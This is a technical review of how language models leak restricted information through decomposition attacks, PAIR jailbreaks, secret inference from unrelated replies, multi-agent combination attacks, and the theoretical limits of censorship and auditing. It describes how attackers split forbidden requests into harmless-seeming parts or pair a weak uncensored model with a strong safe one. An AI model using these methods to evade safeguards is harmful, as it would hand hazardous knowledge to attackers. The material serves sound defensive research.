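On one biology question in the published appendix, the attacking model initially gave the right answer a 10% probability and a wrong one 84%. After three narrow questions about background facts, it raised the probability of the right answer to 98.5%, a large score of 3.25 bits. With PAIR, the probability rose to 80%, a score of 2.4 bits. Even in the PAIR run, the successful prompt and its reply both looked harmless, so a test that only searched for forbidden outputs would have recorded no failure.

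Glukhov and colleagues found that the decomposition attack remained about as effective against a Llama model trained to forget hazardous knowledge. The training cut the model's accuracy from 82% to 44% on WMDP's biology questions and from 56% to 30% on its cybersecurity questions. However, the researchers lacked the computing power to tune the forgetting procedure, and 44% is well above the 25% expected from guessing, so more thorough removal might have worked better.

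The attack sometimes failed because the narrower questions left out context that the answering model needed, such as the computer code under discussion. This was a particular problem in cybersecurity. The attack also failed when the original question asked for a single fact, because the attacking model could only repeat the question. In the language of rules, such a fact is a minimal unsafe set with one member. An ordinary filter can protect it because an attacker cannot request it in harmless parts.

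### Inferring a secret from unrelated replies

Beliefs can shift even when the replies never mention the subject. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, studied secrets in a model's context, which is the text it receives along with a request, such as a user's files or passwords. They define leakage through a predicate inference game. A predicate φ is a yes-or-no property of the context c, for example "the first digit of the code is 1". The game has three steps:

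1. A challenger draws a model and a context c at random.
2. The attacker sends k permitted prompts and receives the model's reply to each.
3. The attacker guesses φ(c) and wins if the guess is right.

The attacker's accuracy is the probability of winning. Identifying a secret with m possible values takes at most ⌈log₂ m⌉ predicates, or three for the lock's eight codes.

Fairoze and colleagues also give an optimal strategy. Before the game, the attacker writes many contexts containing secrets of their own choosing and records how the model replies. This yields an estimate of P(r | p, b), the probability of reply r to prompt p when the predicate has value b. During the game, the attacker computes

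L(b) = P(r₁ | p₁, b) × … × P(rₖ | pₖ, b)

for b = 0 and b = 1, and guesses the value with the larger product. (Strictly, this is optimal when both values are equally likely at the start and the replies are independent once the value is fixed.)

Suppose the lock service refuses to reveal the first digit but will produce random binary digits for anyone. Its attempt to hide the secret biases these digits, so each one is the opposite of the true first digit 60% of the time. A stranger requests ten digits and receives seven 0s and three 1s. The ratio L(1) / L(0) is (0.6 / 0.4)⁷⁻³, or about 5.1, so the stranger's belief that the first digit is 1 rises from 50% to 84%.

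Real models have a similar bias. Fairoze and colleagues gave eight commercial models a random number to keep secret, and all eight refused every direct request for it. The researchers then asked for unrelated material, such as lists of random numbers, and trained a small model to infer the secret from the replies. It recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. After 200,000 training queries, which cost about $5,000, it recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 0.01% expected by chance. For GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, it never did better than chance on secrets of four or more digits.

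These are best-case results for the attacker, since they come from the most revealing prompts and the best inference methods. Requests for numbers leaked the most, and open-ended writing prompts leaked almost nothing. One test, however, used real users' prompts and a one-digit secret. Even after the researchers deleted every digit from the replies, an inference model identified Claude Opus 4.6's secret 61% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

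Fairoze and colleagues attribute the leak to suppression, meaning that a model told to protect a number produces it less often than expected by chance. Across the eight models, suppression and leakage rose together (rank correlation 0.95), mainly because the models that leaked differed sharply from those that did not. Stronger instructions could increase leakage. With two-digit secrets, the researchers recovered 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's digits when a one-line instruction protected the number, and 64% when a long formal policy did.

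The method also works on facts about a user. A trained classifier read Claude Opus 4.6's routine writing and judged whether each of 15 items was in the model's memory of a person. The classifier's true-positive rate exceeded its false-positive rate by 0.319, compared with 0.058 for a language model that only looked for the item in the text. This test covered a single user profile.

In the two-digit results, the best guess was right every time for Claude Opus 4.6, but the probabilities behind the guesses still left at least 2.06 of the original 6.64 bits of uncertainty. An attacker with one chance to open a lock needs only the best guess, so a score based on belief would understate this attacker's success.

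The number of replies an attacker needs depends on how much each one reveals. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measure this as the mutual information I between a reply and the property the attacker wants to know. They derive a minimum of log(1/ε) / I queries to reduce the error rate to ε. In their experiments on attacks such as extracting a model's hidden instructions, an attacker who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries, while one who also saw the model's full reasoning needed a few dozen. The formula suits noisy replies. For the lock, it would require infinitely many queries to reduce the error to zero, although three exact digits are enough.

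Protecting secrets in a model's context is a different problem from withholding harmful knowledge. An attacker can practise on invented secrets, because any number can serve as the secret in the same model's context. Nobody can practise this way on an unknown fact of chemistry, because they would need to know the fact to label the examples. A model can also write an email without its user's password, so a provider could in principle make the replies independent of the password without making them less useful to the user. But in a decomposition attack, the replies leak because they are informative, which is also why other people want them.

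### Whose beliefs, and which answer

An answer's leakage score depends on what the attacker already knows. Revealing the lock's third digit scores 0.25 bits for an attacker who knows none of the digits. It scores 1 bit for an attacker who already knows the other two, because their belief in the correct combination rises from 1/2 to 1.

Scores are largest when the attacker starts out wrong. In an example from Clarkson and colleagues, a password is A, B or C, and the attacker is 98% sure that it is A, with 1% each on B and C. The password is actually C. The attacker tries A and fails, so belief in C rises from 1% to 50%. The log ratio is 5.64 bits, although the password can be stored in two bits. The weighted score is 2.82. The attacker's entropy rises from 0.16 bits to 1, so there would appear to be no leakage if it were measured only as a reduction in uncertainty.

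This makes attacking models harder to compare. Mistral 7B was generally the most effective in Glukhov and colleagues' experiments, but they caution that the models began with different prior probabilities and abilities. A model that is confidently wrong at the start can gain more information from the same replies. A provider does not know the priors of its real attackers, so a score from one attacking model is weak evidence about other attackers.

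The score also requires a known right answer, so the experiment used multiple-choice questions. Choosing from a list is easier than producing an answer, and the options can give clues. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering hazardous material out of training data, identified WMDP biology questions that models could answer from the options alone. Removing them left 868 questions. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) found a similar weakness in a small set of cybersecurity questions. The right answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions on which an attack improved a model's accuracy, and in 14% of the other seven.

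Such clues lower the score if they have already raised the prior, but they can inflate it if a reply merely makes one option sound familiar. The format also limits the score, since an attacker who starts with equal belief in four options can gain at most 2 bits. If the same question were open-ended and the attacker initially assigned the right answer a probability of one in a million, learning it would score about 20 bits.

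For a task such as writing a program, the forbidden set contains every working version, and nobody can list them all with their probabilities. *Measuring the LEAK* (Staples, Cook and Hakak, 2026) avoids this by dividing the attacker's goal into components, giving each a weight, and scoring how far the replies expose each one. With equal weights, the lock example would score 1/3, 2/3 and 1. This method doesn't require estimating anyone's beliefs, but someone has to choose the components and weights, and the score doesn't account for what the attacker already knew.

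### Knowledge and practical ability

An attacker who becomes certain of the lock's code gains 3 bits of information, even if they cannot reach the door. This difference between knowledge and capability matters most in fields where the work is physical.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of standard procedures over eight weeks. Half could use the leading models of mid-2025, without the usual safety classifiers, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), although the models had performed strongly on written biology tests. The models did help somewhat with partial progress, as the group with access to them was ahead at 21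 of 22 intermediate steps.

Results were different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from the two studies that models may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. Multiple-choice leakage is closer to the digital tasks, so a high score is better evidence that an attacker has learned something than that they can put it into practice.

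## Limits on total leakage, and their cost to ordinary users

The leakage score describes an attack after it has happened. To turn it into a safety requirement, a provider has to limit the score in advance for every set of requests an attacker might send. Glukhov and colleagues define such a limit, called information censorship. They also study how leakage from separate replies adds up and how much useful information ordinary users lose under the limit.

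### A cap on expected leakage

A censorship mechanism is anything that stands between the model and the user and may change the reply, such as a filter. Its behaviour may be partly random, so the definition uses an average:

expected leakage = Σ P(h) Σ p(a | h, q) log [p(a | h, q) / p(a | q)].

The outer sum is over the possible transcripts h, and the inner sum is over the forbidden answers a to the question q. A (k, ε)-information censorship mechanism keeps this quantity at or below ε for every set of k requests and every prior in a collection chosen by the provider. The guarantee does not cover attackers whose priors are outside that collection.

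Nobody could check every set of requests, since even a list of 1,000 permitted requests contains more than 10¹⁵ sets of six. Glukhov and colleagues therefore cap the leakage of each reply at ε and use that cap to derive a limit on the total leakage from k replies. This also suits a stateless monitor, because the cap on one reply does not depend on any earlier conversation.

### How separate replies add up

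Their composition theorem states that

leakage of k replies ≤ kε + Σ I(reply j; earlier replies | secret), summed from j = 2 to k.

Each extra term measures how much the earlier replies help someone who already knows the secret to predict reply j (again counting only forbidden answers). If the secret determines every reply, as the lock's code determines its digits, the earlier replies don't help, so the extra terms are zero and the limit is kε.

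The lock example seems to contradict this. Suppose 101 is both the true code and the only forbidden answer. Revealing one digit scores 0.25 bits, so revealing all three should leak at most 0.75 bits, but it scores 3 bits.

The appendix proof avoids this contradiction by averaging over all possible codes, weighted by the attacker's prior. To a stranger, the first digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A 1 leaks 0.25 bits, while a 0 rules out 101 and leaks nothing, so the expected leakage of one digit is ½ × 0.25 = 0.125 bits. All three digits together have a 1/8 chance of confirming 101, which leaks 3 bits, so their expected leakage is ⅛ × 3 = 0.375 bits, three times as much.

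The lock example would also fit the limit if the collection of priors included those of partly informed attackers. The last digit scores 1 bit for someone who knows the other two, so ε would have to be at least 1 bit and the limit for three replies at least 3 bits. But the proof does not use such attackers.

Because of the averaging, the guarantee limits only the leakage an attacker can expect across all possible codes, and the leakage about the actual code can be higher. In the lock example, the actual leakage is eight times the expected leakage.

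Even with this averaging, the theorem is false as stated. One counterexample involves a lock with a two-digit code. A stranger assigns probability 1/8 to the code 11 and 7/16 to each of 10 and 01, and only 11 is forbidden.

| What the stranger learns | Belief in 11 if the reply fits it | Expected leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First digit only | 2/9 | 0.104 |
| Second digit only | 2/9 | 0.104 |
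| Both digits | 1 | 0.375 |

The code determines both replies, so the dependence term is zero and the limit should be 0.208 bits, but the actual leakage is almost twice that. The error is in the last step of the proof, which sums over all possible answers although the leakage measure counts only forbidden ones. The remaining quantity is a mutual information when summed over all answers, so it cannot be negative there, but it can be negative when summed over only the forbidden answers.

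A provider could repair the guarantee by capping the ordinary mutual information between each reply and the secret. If the replies are independent once the secret is fixed, the sum of these caps limits the total information leaked, and the forbidden part cannot exceed that total. However, this rule is stricter because it also counts replies that make an attacker more confident of something harmless, which Glukhov and colleagues wanted to allow.

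Caps on individual replies can also miss leaks that arise from dependence between replies. If the secret is whether the lock's first two digits match, either digit alone reveals nothing about it and so satisfies a cap of zero, but the two together reveal the secret. The theorem assigns the entire leak to the dependence term, since someone who knows that the digits match can predict the second from the first. To estimate that term, a provider would have to examine replies in combination, which the separate caps were meant to avoid.

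The theorem also assumes that the attacker chooses all k requests in advance. But in the experiments by Glukhov and colleagues, the attacking model wrote its second round of questions after receiving the answers to the first.

Nothing the combiner does with the replies can increase expected leakage, as the appendix shows, so a provider does not need to predict how the attacker will assemble the answers. This result assumes an ideal reasoner whose beliefs already reflect everything they know, but a real model may also become more confident just by thinking for longer.

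### Composition in differential privacy

Glukhov and colleagues compare their approach to the history of data privacy. Organisations once released records with the names removed, and attackers identified people by combining several releases. Differential privacy, a response to this problem, adds controlled noise to published statistics so that no individual's data has much effect on them.

Formally, a mechanism M is ε-differentially private if

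P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

for any set of outputs S and any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record. By a standard result, k such releases with fresh noise are together kε-differentially private. This holds whatever the attacker believes beforehand, even if they choose each question after seeing the previous answers. There are no dependence terms because, for a given database, the noise in one release reveals nothing about the noise in another.

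If a small probability δ of exceeding the limit is acceptable, the total can grow more slowly:

total ≤ ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

For 100 releases with ε = 0.1, the simple rule gives a total of 10. The refined rule gives about 6.3 when δ is one in a million.

This success is hard to repeat for harmful knowledge. A survey can report quite accurately what share of people smoke while hiding whether any one respondent does, because a single record hardly changes the result. When the harmful knowledge is a general fact, such as how a process works, there is no larger statistic to publish in its place, so noise that hides the fact from attackers also hides it from everyone else.

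### Randomised response

To show that a mechanism can meet their definition, Glukhov and colleagues adapt randomised response, a technique for asking sensitive survey questions. With probability t, the service returns the model's reply. Otherwise it returns a safe text, such as a blank. The provider sets

t = ε / (largest expected leakage of any single reply),

or t = 1 if that ratio is greater than one. Blanks leak nothing, and the real reply arrives a fraction t of the time, so the average leakage falls to at most ε.

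If the service answers a fraction t of requests and blanks are worthless to ordinary users, those users keep a fraction t of the service's original value. A digit of the lock code has an expected leakage of 0.125 bits, so a cap of 0.0125 bits requires t = 0.1. The service would then leave nine out of ten requests for a digit unanswered, whoever sent them.

An attacker who requests the same digit 22 times has about a 90% chance of receiving it. This does not break the guarantee, because the limit for 22 requests is 22 × 0.0125 = 0.275 bits, more than the digit's full value of 0.125 bits. To keep the limit for 100 requests at 0.125 bits, the service would have to answer only one request in a hundred, so a person with a single innocent question would have a 1% chance of an answer.

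In the classic survey technique, chance sometimes makes a respondent give a false answer, so no single reply is conclusive. In this version, a reply that gets through is as reliable as before. A cap on average leakage allows this. A service that revealed the whole lock code in one request in a thousand would have an expected leakage of only 0.000375 bits. Differential privacy applied to the code would rule out such a service because it restricts every possible output, including rare ones.

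### What ordinary users lose

Randomised response is a crude mechanism, so a better one might cost users less. Glukhov and colleagues therefore derive a limit that applies to every mechanism meeting their cap. They measure usefulness as the mutual information between the service's reply Y and the thing U that an ordinary user wants to know:

I(U; Y) ≤ ε + H(U | secret) + (expected information about permitted answers).

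The proof has two steps. First, the information the reply gives about U is at most the information it gives about the secret plus the uncertainty about U that would remain if the secret were known. Second, the information the reply gives about the secret divides into a forbidden part, which is at most ε, and a permitted part.

Suppose every possible code is a forbidden answer, and an ordinary user wants the first digit for an innocent reason. Knowing the code would answer the user's question, so H(U | secret) is zero. There are also no permitted answers, so the user can learn at most ε bits. If the user instead asks whether the door is red or blue, knowing the code would not help, so H(U | secret) is one full bit and the cap need not restrict the answer.

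The result also depends on how many answers the provider forbids, even though the first digit's value for innocent purposes stays the same. If only 101 is forbidden, the digit carries 0.125 bits of forbidden information and 0.875 bits of permitted information. A cap of 0.125 bits would then let the user learn the digit.

When there are several forbidden questions, the most restrictive one sets the limit, so forbidding more questions can lower the limit but never raise it. The theorem gives only an upper limit, and a real mechanism may fall far below it. If the service applied randomised response with t = 0.1 to every request, the person asking about the door would learn 0.1 bits on average, although the theorem allows 1 bit.

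Mutual information also measures only one kind of usefulness. A person who asks a model to shorten an email may learn almost nothing from the result and still save half an hour.

### How many requests an attacker needs

Limiting what each reply reveals also sets a minimum number of queries that an attacker needs. Kaneko and Baldwin's formula for this minimum is log₂(1/error) / I, where I is the number of bits the attacker gains per query. To reduce the error to 1%, an attacker would need at least 67 queries at 0.1 bits per query, but only seven at 1 bit per query.

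However, the formula can overstate the number of queries an attacker needs, even when replies are randomised rather than exact like the lock's. Suppose a service uses randomised response, answering a yes-or-no question one time in ten and otherwise returning a blank. If both answers are equally likely, each query leaks 0.1 bits. After 38 queries, the chance of having received only blanks is 1.8%, and an attacker who then guesses is wrong half the time. The attacker therefore reaches an overall error of about 0.9% with 29 fewer queries than the formula's minimum.

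The proof begins with Fano's inequality, a standard result linking an attacker's error to their remaining uncertainty. It then replaces the uncertainty the attacker has to remove with log₂(1/error), which does not follow. The paper also gives a sounder version for K equally likely secrets:

queries ≥ [(1 − error) × log₂ K − 1] / I.

This version assumes that replies are independent once the secret is fixed. For a code of 20 binary digits, at 0.1 bits per query and 1% error, it gives a minimum of 188 queries. For the three-digit lock at 1 bit per query, it gives a minimum of two, which is correct, although three are needed. The size of the secret now matters much more than the error rate.

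Kaneko and Baldwin tested their formula on seven models with three kinds of attack: extracting hidden instructions, jailbreaking, and recovering text that a model had been trained to forget. Attackers who saw only the answer text needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw the model's numerical scores for possible next words needed about a hundred, and those who saw the full reasoning needed a few dozen.

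For attacks that adapted to earlier replies, doubling the estimated leakage roughly halved the number of queries. On logarithmic scales, the average slope of queries against leakage was between −1.03 and −0.97 for every model, close to the predicted −1. Attacks that only paraphrased a fixed set of prompts did not follow this pattern, and their slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26. The results support the inverse relationship for adaptive attacks, but they don't rule out attacks that need fewer queries. None of the tests involved decomposition.

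A minimum number of queries guarantees safety only if the provider knows the leak rate for the most revealing request anyone could send. Kaneko and Baldwin's methods give a lower bound on leakage, so a provider relying on their estimates could overestimate how many queries an attacker needs. If the true rate is twice the estimate, the attacker may need only half as many. Their estimates also measure information about whether an attack has succeeded, so a provider cannot use them as leak rates for hazardous knowledge.

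### Chains of agents that each respect a limit

Similar questions arise when several AI agents share a task and each holds private information. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in such systems, distinguishes between what someone can infer from a single response and what they can learn only by combining several.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, study chains in which each agent passes its output to the next. Agent i has a secret Sᵢ, independent of the others, and its output Oᵢ may reveal at most εᵢ about that secret. For a chain of N agents, they prove that

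I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ Σ 2^(N−i) × εᵢ.

If every agent has the same limit ε, the bound for a chain of five is 31ε. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri interpret this as amplification, in which leaks from early agents grow as later agents reuse their output.

But an upper bound does not prove that amplification occurs, and this one is much looser than necessary. The last agent's output can reveal at most ε_N about that agent's own secret. It can reveal no more about earlier agents' secrets than the previous agent's output did, because the last agent learned about them only from that output. Repeating this argument for each earlier agent limits the total leakage to ε₁ + … + ε_N, or 5ε for five agents.

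The measurements do not show exponential growth either. In a test on medical questions with agents based on LLaMA-7B, average estimated leakage roughly doubled, from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. The simple sum would grow by a factor of 2.5, and the exponential bound by a factor of more than ten. The comparison is rough because the agents had no fixed limits and the measured average is not the total in the theorem.

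Training the agents to leak less reduced these figures to 0.06 and 0.14. It also lowered the success rate on benign tasks, from 95% to 89% with two agents and from 87% to 81% with five.

The theorem applies to an observer who sees only the final output. Someone who sees several outputs can learn far more. Suppose the first agent outputs the result of a random coin toss, and the second outputs whether its secret digit matches the toss. Neither output alone reveals anything about the digit, so both agents satisfy a limit of zero, but the two outputs together reveal it completely. A person carrying out a decomposition attack can combine outputs in this way because they keep every reply.

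### Facts divided among several agents

In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested an attacker who questions several agents and combines their answers. In each scenario, every agent had a different table. For example, one table linked customer numbers to names and another linked customer numbers to purchases. In the sensitive scenarios, combining data from the tables revealed something private, for example that a named customer was monitoring a possible heart condition. In the benign scenarios, it answered a harmless question.

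The test used 119 scenarios. The attacking model, Qwen3-32B, received a correct plan for questioning the agents, so poor planning could not make the defences look better than they were. Patil and colleagues compared several defences, including these three:

- **Local reasoning:** each agent considers only its own table.
- **Modelling the questioner:** each agent estimates what the questioner already knows and could infer.
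- **Sharing and voting:** the agents pool their records of questions and replies, and any one of them can block an answer.

The table shows the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which the attacker failed, followed by the percentage of benign scenarios that succeeded.

| Defending model | Local reasoning | Modelling the questioner | Sharing and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 31.1 / 68.9 | 88.8 / 57.1 | 86.5 / 70.2 |
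| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.1 / 65.9 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 89.9 / 69.7 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 / 63.6 | 94.2 / 61.6 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

Modelling the questioner stopped most attacks but made the agents less useful. Sharing and voting stopped nearly as many, and the agents succeeded slightly more often on benign tasks than with local reasoning. This is probably because a shared record, unlike a cap on individual replies, lets agents refuse a question when its answer would complete a sensitive combination and answer it otherwise.

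Patil and colleagues gave a record of earlier questions to agents that already had a list of sensitive combinations. GPT-5's blocking rate rose from 75.9% to 92.1%, with almost no change in benign success, but Qwen3-32B's blocking rate fell from 35.8% to 29.8%.

The blocking rates probably overstate the protection, because they include attacks that failed through the attacker's own mistakes. About a third of benign tasks failed even with local reasoning, so such mistakes may be common. The two stronger defences also relied on the list of sensitive combinations, which, like the rules in a closure model, protects only against combinations that someone has thought of.

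### When a refusal reveals the answer

Randomised response works only if a blank reveals nothing, but many systems refuse for reasons connected to the secret. Database researchers met this problem when designing auditors, programs that decide whether answering a new query would reveal too much in combination with earlier answers. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* distinguishes this task from offline auditing, which looks for breaches after the fact. *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) showed that an offline method cannot simply be reused to decide on new queries, because the refusals may leak information.

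Suppose a user learns that the highest of three salaries is $90,000 and then asks for the highest of the first two. If that figure is below $90,000, answering would reveal that the third person earns $90,000. An auditor that refuses only in that case reveals the same fact by refusing.

A simulatable auditor avoids this by deciding whether to refuse a query based only on that query and the earlier queries and answers. The user already has all of this information, so they can predict each refusal and learn nothing from it. In the salary example, the auditor would refuse the second question whatever the salaries were, because one of the possible answers would reveal too much.

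This protection denies ordinary users some harmless answers. Suppose a stranger asks the lock service, "Is the code 101?" A "yes" would reveal the code, while a "no" would leave seven possibilities. If the service refuses only when the answer is "yes", the refusal gives the code away. A simulatable service must therefore refuse this question whatever the code is, even though for seven of the eight possible codes it could acceptably answer "no".

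*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* instead proposes an auditor that calculates what each refusal reveals and accounts for this when judging later queries. This may allow more answers, but the auditor has to record its refusals as well as its replies.

The wording of a refusal can also leak information. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) points out that a model may reveal that it has some information by saying it cannot provide it, whereas saying it does not know suggests that it lacks the information. A filter that inspects the model's draft answer is not simulatable, because its decision depends on that answer. A filter that reads only the request can have the same weakness if it was trained on the hazardous facts. For example, it might refuse questions about the one method that works and answer questions about methods that do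 not.

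## How model quality and the attacker's own ability change the risk

A better model usually gives more accurate and complete answers, so each answer may be more useful to an attacker. Liao and colleagues prove a theorem that links model quality to the risk of combining a model's answers. The risk also depends on the attacker's own ability. Researchers have studied this by giving a weak model without safeguards access to a strong model that has them, and measuring how much the weak model gains.

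### A bound based on excess loss

The theorem compares two sources of answers. One is the deployed model, which gives answer x to question q with probability P(x | q). The other is the reference distribution P*(x | q), meaning the answers that the training data imply. A model with unlimited data and capacity would learn this distribution exactly. The excess loss is the average divergence between the two:

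Δ = average over questions q of D(P*(· | q) ‖ P(· | q)).

Training lowers a model's prediction loss, which equals Δ plus the entropy of the reference distribution. That entropy does not depend on the model, so when the loss falls, Δ falls by the same amount.

An attacker asks k questions in separate sessions, and a combiner turns the answers into one output. Let R be the probability that this output is forbidden when the deployed model answers, and R* the same probability when the answers come from the reference distribution. Then

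|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2).

The proof combines three standard facts:

1. **Divergence adds up over independent answers.** If each answer has an average divergence of Δ, all k answers together have an average divergence of kΔ.
2. **Processing cannot increase divergence.** The combiner works only from the answers, so the two distributions of combined outputs are at most kΔ apart. This is the data-processing inequality.
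3. **A small divergence limits the change in any probability.** By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(kΔ/2), and so is the change in the probability of a forbidden output.

Because of the second fact, the bound holds for any combiner, as long as the same combiner handles both sets of answers. If the excess loss varies between questions, the sum of the excess losses replaces kΔ.

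Suppose the training data always give the three digits of the lock's code correctly, and a deployed model gets each digit right 90% of the time. The reference risk is 1, and the excess loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105 nats per answer (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The bound is √(3 × 0.105 / 2) ≈ 0.40, so the deployed model's risk must be at least 0.60. The actual risk is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

### When the bound gives no information

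Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so a bound of 1 or more is uninformative. With five answers, the bound reaches 1 when the excess loss is 0.4 nats per answer, or 0.001 nats per token if each answer is 400 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, the excess loss would have to be at most 0.00001 nats per token. Bretagnolle and Huber's sharper inequality always gives a bound below 1, but it still allows a gap of 0.93 at 0.4 nats per answer.

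Safety training weakens the bound further. If the training data contain no refusals, a model that refuses a third of all fragments and otherwise matches the data perfectly has an excess loss of −ln(2/3) ≈ 0.405 nats per answer. That is enough that the five-answer bound rules nothing out. But if the attacker needs all five answers, the refusals cut the risk to (2/3)⁵, or about 13%, of the reference risk. The theorem is therefore better suited to a model trained only to predict text than to a commercial assistant.

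The bound also applies in both directions, so it does not prove that risk rises with scale. Suppose the training data wrongly give the lock's third digit as 0. A model that has learned the data perfectly will never open the lock, while a less accurate model will sometimes give the right digit by mistake, so the better model is safer. Liao and colleagues assume that excess loss does not increase with model size, and they present the result as conditional. If the training data already contain the ingredients of a harmful output, lowering the excess loss narrows the range around the reference risk in which the deployed model's risk must lie. The risk may still rise and fall within that range.

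Finally, the theorem assumes that the attacker chooses all the questions before seeing any answers, so it does not cover an attacker who adapts later questions to earlier answers. The chain rule for divergence could extend the proof to this case, but Δ would then have to be the excess loss on the questions that such an attacker would ask after receiving reference answers. Even in the original version, a low average loss on everyday requests is not enough, because the attacker may ask about subjects on which the model is unusually poor.

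### A lower bound from a chosen target

A second result in the same paper gives a minimum risk without using the reference distribution. Choose one forbidden output z for each set of questions, and let the target loss L be the average of −ln P(z), where P(z) is the probability that the combiner produces exactly z. Then

R ≥ e^(−L).

The bound holds because z belongs to the forbidden set, so the whole set is at least as probable as z. In the lock example, the model gives all three digits correctly with probability 0.729. The target loss is 0.316 nats, so the bound is e^(−0.316), or 0.729. The bound equals the risk because only one output opens the lock.

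With many forbidden outputs, the evaluator can spread the target over several of them. If this target distribution has entropy H, the bound becomes R ≥ e^(H − L). Suppose a program has four working versions and the combiner produces each one 10% of the time. If the target is spread evenly over the four, H is ln 4, L is ln 10, and the bound is 0.4, which is the total probability of the four versions.

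For longer texts, the bound is usually far too low to be a realistic estimate of the risk. A 400-token target with a loss of only 0.1 nats per token has a total loss of 40 nats, so the guaranteed risk is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The model might still produce an equally harmful text in different words almost every time. A falling target loss can show that a particular text is becoming easier to recover, but it is weak evidence about the overall probability of harm.

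### Recovering instructions that the training data left out

Liao and colleagues tested whether larger models are better at recovering a text from scattered facts. They took 100 instructions from WikiHow, a website of how-to guides, and had a language model break each one into separate facts. They added these facts, but not the original instructions, to a collection of web text. They trained small three-layer models with widths from 32 to 512 on this collection and measured how well each predicted the missing instructions.

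The loss fell during training and was lower for wider models. But wider models predict most text better, so their lower loss alone does not show that they used the scattered facts. The researchers therefore added a control, which the paper describes in two different ways.

According to the main text, the control was a second set of 100 instructions whose facts were also in the training data. If so, a difference between the sets might only show that one was easier to predict. The appendix describes a more informative test, in which the researchers trained one group of models on facts from the target instructions and another on facts from different instructions, then tested both on the targets. The models trained on the relevant facts did better, and their advantage grew with model width.

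If the appendix is right, the experiment is evidence that wider models make better use of related facts. But it did not test a decomposition attack, because nobody asked the models separate questions or combined their answers. The researchers also reported the average loss per token, whereas the lower bound on risk requires the loss on the whole text.

### The comparison on 600 harmful tasks

A second experiment did use separate questions. Liao and colleagues collected 600 harmful tasks, 50 from each of 12 fields. A 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with its refusals removed split each task into five neutrally worded questions. Eight models each answered all 3,000 questions, and the same Qwen2.5 model then combined each set of five answers.

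Four language models judged pairs of combined outputs for the same task and chose the one more useful for carrying it out. A result counted only if at least three judges agreed. Larger models tended to win within both the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families. In a separate test, judges scored each output on its own from 0 to 1, based on how convincing and specific it was.

| Answering model | Full refusals | Partial refusals | Average score of combined output |
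|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.845 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 4.5% | 0.940 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.2% | 4.1% | 0.960 |
| Gemma3-1B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 0.915 |
| Gemma3-12B | 3.2% | 11.2% | 0.950 |
| Gemma3-27B | 5.4% | 8.7% | 0.955 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 11.1% | 5.0% | 0.945 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.8% | 19.2% | 0.980 |

The largest Gemma model refused more often than the smallest, but its answers were still more useful to the combiner. GPT-5.2 had the most partial refusals and the highest score. In a partial refusal, a model declines or adds a warning but still provides relevant information, and the combiner can ignore the warning. Full refusals give the combiner less information, which may explain why DeepSeek-Chat did comparatively poorly in the pairwise tests.

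The evidence for the size trend is limited. The four judges often disagreed. When they compared Qwen3-32B with GPT-5.2, at least three agreed on 80.8% of the tasks, but all four agreed on only 20.5%. The individual scores were also bunched near the top, with every judge's median at the maximum of 1. No human experts checked the outputs. Models within a family can also differ in their safety training, so size may not be the only cause.

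The experiment also did not test what the combiner could do without any answers. Qwen3-0.6B is a very small model, yet outputs based on its short answers scored 0.845. The combiner had instructions to use only those answers, but it was a much larger model and may have added information that was not in them. An output also did not have to be correct to score well. The comparison can therefore suggest which models help more, but not how much any of them helps.

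### Combining a weak model with a strong one

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, model an attacker with access to several models. At each turn, the attacker reviews the earlier prompts and outputs, then chooses a model and a new prompt. The attacker wins if, within N turns, some output o passes a test, written r(o) = 1. With only one model available, the setup describes ordinary misuse of that model.

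The definition of misuse needs a limit on the attacker's own ability. Otherwise, someone who can already write the forbidden output would count as misusing a model just by asking it to copy that output. Jones and colleagues therefore consider attackers who must automate the work or who want something beyond human ability.

In experiments that combined two models, a strong model did the difficult, harmless parts of a task. The easy, harmful parts went to a weak model, which lacked the strong model's skill but usually complied with harmful requests that the strong model refused. This widens the range of possible attacks, because only the parts sent to the strong model have to look acceptable.

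In one experiment, the task was to produce working code with a deliberate security flaw, using 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. The strong model wrote ordinary code and the weak model altered it. The researchers compared this with two baselines. In the first, a single model attempted the whole task at once. In the second, a single model did both steps, which shows whether splitting the task helps even without a second model. The table gives success rates in percent, and the last column gives the gain in percentage points over the better baseline.

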